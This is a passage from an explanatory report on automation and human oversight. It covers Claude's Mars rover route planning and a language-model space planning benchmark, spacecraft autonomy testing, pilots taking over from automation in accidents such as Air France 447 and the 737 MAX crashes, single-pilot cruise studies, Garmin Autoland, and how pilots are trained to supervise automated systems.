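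The drivers also corrected the route, though Anthropic says only minor changes were needed. In one place, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples beside a narrow passage more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. NASA describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners", which is more accurate for Claude's draft than for the commands sent to Mars.

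The drives show that a language model can produce a usable route when experts prepare the task and check the result. It is not known whether its routes are as good as those of human drivers, because nobody has published a comparison on the same ground. The rover also chose its own path between waypoints, so a successful drive is partly evidence for the rover's own navigation. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows how engineers review the rover's choices afterwards. Engineers estimate that Claude could halve the time needed to plan a route, but the saving will depend on how much checking they continue to do. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reported that NASA was still testing an AI tool for preparing routes in August 2026.

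A simulation can show that a plan is possible without showing that it is worth carrying out. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five language-model systems on 35 space planning problems, such as scheduling satellite images and radio contacts. A separate program checked whether each plan was physically possible and scored its value. The table includes the scores for stereo imaging, which requires pairs of pictures taken from suitable angles. The best specialised planning programs averaged 96 on those problems.

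| Language model | Valid plans out of 35 | Average score for stereo imaging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 69 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 | 19 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 23 | 0 |

Every plan from the Kimi system was valid, but its stereo plans produced almost no usable pairs. This was partly because the instructions were ambiguous about the direction of one angle. On four of the seven kinds of problem, the best language-model system scored higher than the specialised programs or published solutions used for comparison. The scores are a poor guide to which model is best, because there were only five test problems of each kind and newer models have since been released. They are better evidence that checking a plan's validity is a separate task from checking its value.

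### Why missions hesitate

A planner that fails on one day in 100 may be unacceptable if that failure could end the mission. Space agencies can rarely repair a spacecraft, and they get few chances to test a new planner in flight. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a "trust gap", in which teams do not trust autonomous systems that have had little testing and so do not test them much.

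MAPGEN's users had a different reason to hesitate, because even a reliable planner lacked some information about what they wanted. Such caution is easier to justify for a drive near soft sand than for an extra photograph. It can also leave a rover idle, as it did for hours with Perseverance, so it makes sense to give a planner freedom over low-risk activities first. Planners also take a long time to develop, and Perseverance's took seven years from the start of development to regular use.

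Hobbs and colleagues propose testing in stages. Engineers start with a computer simulation, then run the software on the spacecraft's processor, add real control hardware, and finally test in orbit. At each stage, the software's decisions should change the state of the simulated spacecraft, which affects the next decision. Recorded sensor data cannot test this feedback, because the data stay the same whatever the software does.

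Researchers tried the method on a small satellite whose neural network chose where to point a sensor. The sensor had to stay within 30 degrees of its target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the processor, and eight with control hardware. The processor tests revealed an error in calculating the pointing commands and showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between them. In orbit, the satellite behaved much as the ground tests predicted. However, the team made the published comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position, which it could not have known precisely beforehand.

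### Limits during flight

Tests cannot cover every situation, so Hobbs and colleagues also propose two protections during flight. A watchdog predicts when the controller is likely to perform badly. A guardrail changes or blocks commands that would break a limit. For example, if the network commanded the sensor to point 40 degrees from the Sun, one kind of guardrail would change the command just enough to point it 45 degrees away. Another would switch to a simpler controller, or put the satellite in a safe mode that turns its solar panels towards the Sun and contacts the ground. Switching tends to interrupt the mission more often than necessary, but it does not require access to the detailed control commands.

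During the orbital test, the watchdog's prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the sensor moved more than 30 degrees from its target at about 1,250 seconds. The satellite was turning away to avoid the Sun, which was correct when it could not also keep the sensor on target. A watchdog that switched off the controller because of this warning could have made things worse. One event cannot show how often the watchdog would give false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues left the guardrail's results to a later paper, so their case study does not show how well the guardrail would protect a spacecraft that is out of contact.

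A guardrail can enforce only the limits people have given it. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* that designers also have to decide what a spacecraft may do when it needs help and none arrives in time. In the example without heating, suppose the imaging ends at minute 31, one minute after the last safe start for the drive. The rover could skip the drive, or start it and stop wherever it is at minute 120. If a signal's round trip takes 40 minutes, an answer from Earth would arrive at minute 71 at the earliest, so the team has to choose between these options before it sends the plan.

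## Taking over from automation, and flying with fewer pilots

An airliner has to keep flying, so it cannot switch to a safe mode and wait for help as a spacecraft in trouble often can. When its automation fails or reaches a limit, the pilots must take over in whatever time remains. Plans to leave one pilot alone in the cockpit depend on how quickly a pilot can take over.

### The time a takeover needs

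To take over, a pilot has to detect that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do and act. The aircraft then needs time to respond.

At Alice Springs, the Embraer was about 1,500 feet above the ground when the crew pulled up. Descending at 3,000 feet a minute, it would have hit the ground in 30 seconds. Suppose a pilot in that position takes 10 seconds to notice the steep descent, 12 to work out which mode caused it, 3 to choose a response and 2 to carry it out, and the aircraft takes 5 seconds to stop descending. The total of 32 seconds is too long. A pilot who pulls up before working out the mode needs only 20 seconds.

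This is why crews memorise the first actions for some emergencies. Memorising them works only if they are safe whatever the cause.

The time people need to take over from automation and the time they have both vary greatly. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) collects several figures for a European study of flying airliners with fewer pilots.

| Situation | Time a person may need | Time available |
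|---|---|---|
| A colleague becomes subtly incapacitated | 30 seconds to 4 minutes to notice | Minutes in a stable cruise, seconds near the ground |
| The cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet | Long enough to recognise it and put on an oxygen mask | 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness |
| A sleeping pilot has to take control | Up to 35 minutes to recover fully from waking | As long as the other pilot and the autopilot can cope |

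### Startle and silent compensation

Startle is the body's automatic reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. The muscles tense, the heart speeds up and attention shifts to the source. A surprise, such as an unexpected mode change, can occur without startle. An autopilot that disconnects during a quiet cruise may cause both. The reflex passes quickly, but pilots may think less clearly for some time afterwards and act before they have diagnosed the problem.

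Automation can also use up the time available to deal with a problem before anyone knows about it. Suppose ice builds up unevenly on the wings, and the autopilot has to apply one more degree of aileron (the control surface that rolls the aircraft) each minute to keep the wings level. If it can apply at most 15 degrees, the aircraft flies normally for 15 minutes. The autopilot then disconnects, and the pilot has to supply all 15 degrees at once. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the force growing.

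The China Airlines 747 that fell 30,000 feet near San Francisco had a similar problem after an engine lost power. The outcome was worse in January 1997, when ice caused Comair flight 3272, an Embraer 120 approaching Detroit, to crash. As the aircraft turned left, it banked more and more steeply even though the autopilot was countering the roll. When the bank passed 45 degrees, the autopilot disconnected automatically. The aircraft rolled almost upside down within seconds, and all 29 people on board died.

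A warning that the autopilot is working unusually hard would give pilots back some of this time, so they could take over while the aircraft was still easy to control.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left to rest a few minutes earlier, and two co-pilots were flying. Ice crystals then blocked the pitot probes, which measure the air pressure that the aircraft uses to calculate its speed. The table is based on the final report that the French accident investigation agency, the BEA, published in 2012.

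| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The speed readings disagree, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect, and the computers no longer protect against a stall | The co-pilot on the right takes control and pulls the nose up |
| 46 seconds | The aircraft has climbed steeply towards 38,000 feet and lost speed, and a continuous stall warning begins | The co-pilot keeps pulling |
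| About 1 minute | Valid speeds have returned to the displays | Neither pilot identifies the stall |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | It hits the sea | |

The pilots noticed the problem almost at once and said they had lost the speeds, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The aircraft was flying almost level at a safe speed, and would have stayed safe for some time if they had roughly kept its pitch and thrust. The co-pilot instead pulled the nose up, which left them less than a minute to respond.

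The BEA attributed much of this to surprise. It noted that the flight director bars disappeared and reappeared several times and sometimes indicated that the nose should go up. The failure also removed the computers' stall protection just as the co-pilot began flying by hand at high altitude, which he had little practice doing.

The stall warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the data behind the warning as invalid and silenced the alarm, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the measured speed rose and the alarm sounded again. A pilot who judged each action by the alarm would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

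The captain got back to the cockpit in just over a minute and a half, but the aircraft was already deep in the stall. He had missed the steep climb that caused it, and had to work out what was happening from displays that his colleagues did not understand.

### The response Boeing assumed

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. If it relies on pilots to correct a failure, it needs an estimate of how quickly and reliably they will do so. Boeing's estimate for one function of the 737 MAX was badly wrong.

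The function, called MCAS, pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when the aircraft's angle to the airflow became too steep. It relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings from that sensor triggered it repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

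In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to an unwanted movement of the stabiliser. Boeing had expected them to recognise the movement, counter it with the control column and trim switches, and if necessary follow an existing procedure to cut off the stabiliser's electric motor. It had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating the faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not get the other warnings that such a fault causes.

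| What Boeing assumed | What the crews faced |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise the fault | A stall warning shook the control column from about the time of take-off, and the speed and altitude readings disagreed |
| Pilots would counter the movement with the column and trim | MCAS stopped when they used the trim switches, but could start again five seconds after they let go |
| Pilots would use the procedure for a runaway stabiliser | The stabiliser moved in bursts instead of continuously, and the pilots' manuals had not described MCAS |

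The pilot's response time mattered because MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. If a pilot responded in four seconds, the time assumed in US guidance, the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees, but if the pilot took ten, it would move the full 2.5. According to a US House of Representatives committee, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic.

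The Ethiopian crew cut off the stabiliser's electric motor about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. The engines were still near take-off thrust, and by then the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to turn the stabiliser's manual wheel. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Some pilots could do what Boeing expected. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor with a third pilot in the cockpit to help, and completed the flight. But a safety case depends on nearly every crew succeeding, including one that has never heard of the system and is dealing with several alarms.

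Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once each time the angle becomes too steep. It also limited the movement so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. This is a stronger remedy than more training alone, because a crew that is slow to diagnose the fault can still control the aircraft.

### One pilot in the cruise

The Lion Air crew that coped had three pilots, but some manufacturers want just one pilot at the controls for part of each long flight. Long-haul flights now often carry a third or fourth pilot so that the pilots can take turns resting. Extended minimum-crew operations, or eMCO, would use only two pilots. During the cruise, one would fly alone for up to about two and a half hours while the other slept. Single-pilot operations, or SiPO, would use one pilot for the whole flight.

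The manufacturers argue that the cruise is the quietest part of a flight and that automation already does most of the work. Pilots also now fly alone for short periods when a colleague goes to the toilet or takes a controlled rest, a nap of up to 45 minutes. Supporters of eMCO say it would give pilots more chances to sleep and let airlines use fewer pilots.

According to *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), Airbus said in 2022 that a suitable aircraft should manage a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, reduce workload, give more help with failures, cope better with abnormal events, make errors less likely and allow a safe toilet break. The manufacturers did not explain how their aircraft would do this, so the researchers could not judge whether the aircraft would succeed.

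Rutten, Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit unless regulators allowed longer working days for crews that rest this way, and they found no sign of such a change. If regulators did allow it, a flight might depend on its pilots resting as planned. Pilots told the researchers that waking a colleague early could then mean not reaching the destination, which would put pressure on the lone pilot to continue without help.

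### A captain at the coffee bar

EASA commissioned the study, and the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led it. The researchers compared one-pilot and two-pilot cruise flight across many events, from a radio call to an engine failure. They used published research, interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. They also consulted Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and pilots' associations (Ferraiuolo, 2025, *Final report on stakeholder engagement*).

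*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the larger experiment. In September 2024, nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator. In one, a passenger became gradually more ill off the coast of Portugal. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed between Scotland and Iceland.

The captain always took the rest, which meant waiting in a briefing room or at the coffee bar. When the first officer called for help, the captain returned within about two minutes. To simulate the effects of waking up, the captain could not take part in any actions or decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

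In eight of the 18 flights, the first officer began a diversion without waiting for the captain. The crew later chose a different airport in four of those eight. One first officer had picked Lisbon, overlooking a notice that meant the aircraft would have to land with a strong tailwind, and the airport later closed because of the wind.

Waiting also had a disadvantage. One first officer kept flying towards Iceland until the captain could take part, which took the aircraft farther from the British airports. At 480 knots, an aircraft travels 120 nautical miles in 15 minutes.

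Many captains also broke the 15-minute rule, in five of the medical flights and six of the hydraulic ones, often to help calculate the landing distance. Several pilots called the rule artificial. Its purpose is sensible, since people who have just woken are poor judges of their own fitness, but it gives little protection when most crews break it in an emergency.

Three of the nine first officers rated their mental workload during the hydraulic failure between 8 and 10 out of 10. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot and noticed only because an alarm sounded. Pilots said the A350's automation had made the failure manageable and that it would have been much harder to handle in an older aircraft.

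The experiment had no comparison group in which both pilots stayed in the cockpit, so it cannot show how many of the poor first choices a second pilot would have prevented. The captains had not slept, so the experiment also cannot show whether a groggy captain who joins in early does more good than harm.

### Four minutes after waking

In the other experiment, the resting pilots did sleep. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, put five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator early in the morning to study sleep inertia, the grogginess that impairs thinking after a person wakes. For three crews, an airport closure cut the rest short, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed their rest and had the same fire about 40 minutes later. The table gives the average time from the fire warning to each step.

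| Step | Rest cut short (3 crews) | Rest completed (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Press the engine's fire button | 1.0 minute | 0.9 minutes |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.2 minutes | 1.0 minute |
| Release the second extinguisher | 2.0 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Clear the warning | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

The last difference comes largely from one crew that took 11 minutes, and clearing the warning is not urgent. The more important steps took about as long in both groups, which is mildly reassuring. But the captain had been awake throughout and could do much of the work, so the crew's speed is weak evidence of how alert the other pilot was. One of the three pilots whose rest ended early did not think he was fit to act, and the captain had to check his own actions.

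The test was also fairly easy. The researchers could measure the sleep of only two resting pilots in this group, and both woke from the lightest stage of sleep about four minutes before the fire. A pilot woken from deep sleep by a fire alarm could be in a much worse state.

Fatigue in the pilot left at the controls may be the bigger problem. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. However, the pilots had arrived at three in the morning after less than four hours' sleep on average, and the captains could not have coffee or food during the flight. No crew flew the same period with both pilots awake, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being alone from that of having slept so little.

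### Why equal safety could not be shown

Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not show that eMCO would cause more accidents. EASA's test requires proof that eMCO is as safe as current operations, and several gaps prevented eMCO from passing.

One problem with flying with fewer pilots is detecting when a pilot is incapacitated. In an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no equipment that could match a human colleague across the whole range of symptoms. A cabin crew member could check every 15 minutes, but the average delay would be seven and a half minutes if the problem began at a random moment. A brief check might also miss a pilot who is confused but awake, and a cargo aircraft may have no cabin crew.

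Complete incapacitation is rare, but having a second pilot matters a great deal when it happens. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US accident data from the 1980s. In 51 cases on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot landed safely. In 32 cases on charter and similar flights, 32 people died, all of them on flights with one pilot. The comparison is rough because the aircraft and operations differed. It also doesn't directly cover eMCO, where a second pilot would be on board but asleep.

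That sleeping pilot might not be able to help in time. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, they could have as little as 15 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask. The researchers could not say whether this was feasible.

They also found no full replacement for the second pilot's checks. A computer can confirm that the pilot is shutting down the engine that is on fire, but it could not easily question a poor choice of airport. Toilet breaks are another obstacle, because healthy people go a little more than two hours between visits on average, and the pilot at the controls would be alone for longer than that.

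The manufacturers can fairly reply that the researchers mostly assessed today's cockpits because details of the new equipment were not available. But the manufacturers could have supplied those details themselves, and regulators cannot approve equipment based on what it is meant to do.

### The case against, and changes since 2025

*Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, which IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA presented to the United Nations' aviation agency in August 2025, makes the fullest case against eMCO. These international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers argue that two pilots sitting side by side share an understanding of the situation and notice each other's errors and signs of decline. They also argue that airlines want eMCO for economic reasons rather than safety, and that new pilots would have less time to learn from experienced ones.

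The points about cross-checking and incapacitation agree with EASA's study. The claim about fatigue is weaker because it relies on early research that could not separate the effects of working alone from those of lack of sleep. The federations also say that eMCO would raise airlines' costs, but give no figures. They have an interest in protecting jobs, just as the manufacturers have an interest in selling the aircraft.

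EASA wants to see better cockpit technology before it considers changing the size of the crew. Gilbert reported in June 2025, in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, that the agency had taken this position in the January 2025 edition of its aviation safety plan. In the longer term, EASA foresees a "smart cockpit" that monitors pilots' alertness and reduces their workload. Manufacturers would first have to prove its benefits on normal flights with two pilots. This order is sensible because the second pilot protects the flight if the equipment fails and reveals what it misses. According to EASA's *Fatigue Risk Management*, the agency proposed new working-time rules in February 2026 for some commercial flights that already have one pilot, but those rules do not open airliners to eMCO.

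Both sides can also cite evidence that pilots are already tired. In an August 2026 survey by the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, about 75 percent of respondents reported at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. A microsleep is a very short, involuntary episode of sleep. The association's earlier survey found the same figure, according to ETSC's *Survey raises concerns over commercial pilot fatigue in Europe* (2023).

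These are pilots' own reports, collected by a body that campaigns for stricter fatigue rules, and tired pilots may be more likely to answer. The figure is also a share of pilots rather than flights, so a pilot who nodded off once counts as much as one who did so every night. Even a much lower share would be a serious problem for eMCO, because nobody would be sitting beside a pilot who fell asleep. Supporters can reply that more sleep during the flight would reduce the problem, but the experiments were too small to show whether it would.

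### When the automation takes over

A machine can also take over from people. Some small aircraft that a pilot may legally fly alone have a system that lands them if the pilot cannot. The best known is Garmin Autoland, which US regulators first approved in 2020. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically if the pilot appears unable to respond.

The system first chooses an airport. It rules out those that are beyond the aircraft's range or lack a suitable runway, then compares the weather, wind and terrain at the others. It needs a runway with a satellite-guided approach that the autopilot can follow, so the nearest airport may not qualify. Unlike the diversion recommenders that advise a pilot, it acts on its choice without waiting for approval.

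Next it plans a route that avoids high ground and bad weather and leaves enough distance to descend. Suppose the aircraft is 14,000 feet above the chosen airport and 12 nautical miles away. At 1,500 feet a minute it needs just over nine minutes to descend, and at 200 knots it covers about 31 nautical miles in that time. The system therefore has to add about 19 nautical miles, for example by circling.

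It also sets the transponder to the emergency code and uses an automated voice to tell controllers and other pilots where it is going. It cannot negotiate with them, so controllers have to clear other traffic out of its way. After landing, it brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically, announced that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

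Both pilots were conscious and could have switched the system off. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said they left it on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. The system also did not let them keep some of its functions and take back others. They monitored it and were ready to intervene, which made this management by exception.

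Their decision to leave the system on was reasonable, because otherwise they would have had to plan a safe descent through mountains themselves while wearing masks and dealing with an unexplained failure. But one success is weak evidence of the system's reliability, since a system that failed one time in five would still have an 80 percent chance of succeeding on its first use.

The flight also shows how hard it is for a machine to detect that a person needs help. The false announcement did little harm, because controllers would have cleared the way for an aircraft with a pressure failure anyway. In an airliner, an unnecessary takeover could divert hundreds of passengers or interrupt a crew already dealing with the problem. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck concluded that an airliner with only one pilot would need to be able to fly and land by itself. Such an aircraft would then have to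 detect an incapacitated pilot almost instantly during take-off and landing, without taking control from one who was merely busy.

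## Training people to supervise automation

When automation hands control to a pilot, the outcome depends partly on what the pilot has learned and still remembers. Supervising automation takes several skills, and practising one may do little to improve the others. The table lists five of these skills, each with a question an instructor might ask to test it.

| What a pilot has to learn | A question that tests it |
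|---|---|
| How the automation behaves | In flight level change, what will the aircraft do if you extend the speedbrakes? |
| When to use which parts of it | A controller gives you a new heading close to the runway. Do you use the FMS, the panel or your hands? |
| How to monitor | What should the altitude be in two minutes, and where will you look to check? |
| How to intervene | The other pilot has ignored two warnings that the aircraft is too high. What do you do? |
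| How to do the task unaided | The map has failed. Where are you, and what comes next on the chart? |

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that airline training may emphasise which modes to select rather than the logic behind them. Some trainers also said that pilots got used to "watching things happen" in simulators and then, when they had to fly by hand, reacted to the aircraft instead of thinking ahead.

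Some airlines teach pilots to choose among ranked levels of automation. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123, 2022), a guide for airlines, advises against relying on this approach because pilots can switch the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director on and off separately. This gives eight combinations, most of which have no obvious rank. The guide recommends practising several of them, including hand flying with the autothrottle on and the flight director off.

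### Which skills fade

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported training people to fly on instruments and testing them again after four months without flying. The trainees could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well if they had learned these skills thoroughly. They had lost much more of their ability to remember procedures, keep track of their position and recognise abnormal situations.

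Airline pilots keep flying but leave much of the work to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether the same division appears among them. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator into Memphis, an airport most had never used. A pilot working for the researchers sat in the other seat and did routine tasks on request, but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

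During the arrivals, pilots flew with the autopilot, by hand with the flight director, and by hand without it. They strayed off course on one of 96 hand-flown assignments. They were more than 10 knots off the assigned speed on 19 percent of hand-flown assignments, compared with 8 percent on autopilot. They were more than 300 feet off the assigned altitude on 10 percent of hand-flown assignments, compared with 2 percent on autopilot.

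Casner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the conditions in the arrivals and concluded that the pilots had largely kept their hand-flying skills. That conclusion is fair for steering but less certain for speed and altitude, because the error rates more than doubled and a test of 16 pilots can easily miss a real difference. The researchers suspected that some pilots had trouble using the autothrottle without the autopilot, which would be a gap in knowledge rather than a loss of hand-flying skill.

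The pilots did worse when they had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the FMS.

| Task without the FMS | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 |

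Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Nearly all the pilots remembered how to work the radios, but many lost track of where they were or what they had to do next. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart but never descended to it.

The researchers also disabled the alerts that normally identify a faulty instrument. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. In another test, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, much as on Air France 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots came close enough to a stall to trigger the warning. Eight pilots had no more than two stall warnings before they resolved the problem, and the other eight had between four and 13.

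Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in errors. The study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow the flight closely while the computer navigates keep their own skills in practice. Another possible explanation is that weaker navigators find the task less absorbing.

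The experiment tested these pilots on one day, with no results from years earlier and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so it does not show how much skill they had lost. Some loss is likely, since all 16 reported considerable early training with radio beacons and none still practised using them.

### What accident reports can show

The PARC/CAST group found a manual handling error in more than 60 percent of the accident reports it reviewed. This figure cannot establish that automation has eroded pilots' skills, though people often cite it as evidence of that.

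The figure covers a single set of accidents, so it can't show whether pilots' flying skills have declined over time. The share of accidents involving handling errors could rise even if pilots flew as well as ever. Suppose an airline industry has 100 accidents in a decade, 30 of them involving handling errors. In the next decade, terrain warnings and better navigation prevent 50 of the other 70. Handling errors are then involved in 30 of 50 accidents, so their share has doubled from 30 to 60 percent even though the number of such accidents is the same.

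The group also chose accidents in which control of the flight path or energy had played a part, which makes handling errors more likely to appear. Its category of handling errors was broad, and included wrong flap settings and missed taxiways. In the accidents, handling errors tended to occur alongside poor understanding of the automation and difficult transitions from automatic to manual flight. A pilot who pulls the wrong way after a confusing disconnection may have good handling skills but have misunderstood the situation.

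Almost every group that the researchers interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual skill, but few could provide direct evidence because airlines rarely collect it, so it is unclear whether skill has declined. The researchers cited a 1995 comparison by Veillette and colleagues, who found that pilots of more automated aircraft moved the controls differently from pilots of less automated ones, particularly in abnormal situations. This comes closer to direct evidence, although the two groups of pilots may have differed in other ways.

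A study by Michael Gillen, published by the Flight Safety Foundation in 2010, reported worse results than Casner's. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016) summarises the study. Thirty experienced US airline pilots flew basic manoeuvres by hand, using only the instruments that would remain after an automation failure. On a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs. Yet 80 percent said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet.

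Gillen's pilots had to meet a certification standard, while Casner's only had to avoid deviations large enough to matter in operation, so a pilot could fall short of Gillen's standard and still meet Casner's. The kind of hand flying pilots do may also explain why Gillen's fell short despite their practice. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two practised with everything off. The flight director calculates the pitch and bank needed, so pilots who follow it practise little more than moving the controls.

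### Trials of training methods

Teaching pilots the rules behind the modes can improve their flying. In Feary and colleagues' experiment, extra training in the vertical guidance logic did so even without the new display. This result supports teaching pilots what each annunciation implies for the aircraft's path and speed, but it does not show whether they would remember the rules a year later.

Exposing people to automation failures during training may also make them check the automation's output more thoroughly. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people who used a computer's advice to diagnose faults in a simulated process plant. Those who had received wrong advice in training later checked more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses. The participants were not pilots, and more checking is useful only if people then reject the bad advice.

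Unpredictability matters in training because pilots can learn to handle the test events without learning the underlying skill. In a 2013 NASA study described by the Office of Inspector General, airline pilots faced abnormal events both in the scripted form familiar from training and in less predictable forms. The researchers concluded that responses learned in training may not carry over well to real flights. Results from Casner and colleagues hint at the same problem. Seven of their 16 pilots had at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings at their airlines, but they handled the three instrument failures no better than the other nine. Only a large benefit would have shown up in groups that small, but the researchers suspected that airlines rehearse the same few failures.

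Landman and colleagues (2018) trained 20 pilots to handle aircraft control problems. Half practised in a predictable way, and half practised with varied problems they could not anticipate. The second group did better in a surprise test after the training. This is good evidence for varying the scenarios, but weak evidence that the benefit would last for pilots whose next surprise comes two years later.

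Airlines may also be rehearsing the wrong manoeuvres. Pilots and instructors told the PARC/CAST group that abandoning a landing with all engines working was surprisingly hard, because an aircraft that is light and at high power climbs quickly and may have to level off almost at once. In observations of ordinary flights, crews abandoned only 3 percent of unstable approaches, but they exceeded a limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps, in 98 percent of those cases.

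An exercise can also end too early. The FAA gives the example of a stabiliser that starts to move by itself. If the instructor stops once the pilot has completed the memorised steps, nobody learns whether the pilot could have diagnosed the fault, talked to controllers and landed the damaged aircraft. Running the whole scenario takes longer, so an airline has to drop something else or pay for more simulator time. Casner and colleagues suggest that cheaper computer-based simulators could maintain navigation and diagnosis skills, which don't depend on the feel of the controls.

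### Practising monitoring and intervention

Monitoring is harder to teach because a pilot who does it well may do nothing visible. The FAA's guide suggests habits such as mentally flying the aircraft while the autopilot is on, reading the mode annunciation after every change on the panel, and checking the modes and instruments again after any distraction. Casner and Schooler's work on mind-wandering suggests that pilots could keep up these habits more easily during a turn than during hours of cruise.

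Pilots can also practise rough checks on the computer's figures. A crew that knows the usual take-off speed for a given weight can spot a gross error without repeating the calculation. The guide recommends deciding beforehand what to do about a discrepancy. At the gate the crew has time to look for the cause, but just before the descent it may be safer to switch to a simpler, more cautious plan.

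The FAA recommends that the pilot monitoring intervene in steps. If the aircraft drifts above the glide path, for example, the pilot monitoring says so, then suggests a correction, and takes control if the other pilot still does not respond. Crews should also practise exchanging roles, because a pilot whose colleague has just taken control may keep trying to work out why instead of starting to monitor. In some accidents and incidents, both pilots ended up flying and neither was monitoring.

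Sometimes changing a procedure works better than training people to cope with it. One airline required an announcement to passengers as the aircraft climbed or descended through 10,000 feet. This distracted one pilot just when controllers were likely to change the radio frequency or the altitude, so the airline dropped the announcement.

Monitoring drills are difficult to evaluate without a way to measure monitoring. FAA inspectors told the Office of Inspector General that they could assess it only by listening for the required callouts. Experts suggested measuring whether pilots detect changes to the autopilot settings. If an instructor made five changes in a session and pilots had to catch all five to pass, a pilot who normally detects 90 percent of changes would still fail about 41 percent of the time, while one who detects 65 percent would pass about 12 percent of the time. Such a test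 is therefore more useful for comparing training methods across many pilots than for passing or failing one pilot.

### Rules and audits

The 2016 audit examined how the FAA oversees this training. The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines and reviewed 19 of their plans for initial simulator training. Only five plans specifically mentioned pilot monitoring. Eight of the airlines covered it in courses on crew teamwork, but the auditors considered these no substitute for teaching pilots how to divide their attention. Plans that don't mention monitoring may still include some practice in it, so the count doesn't measure what pilots learned.

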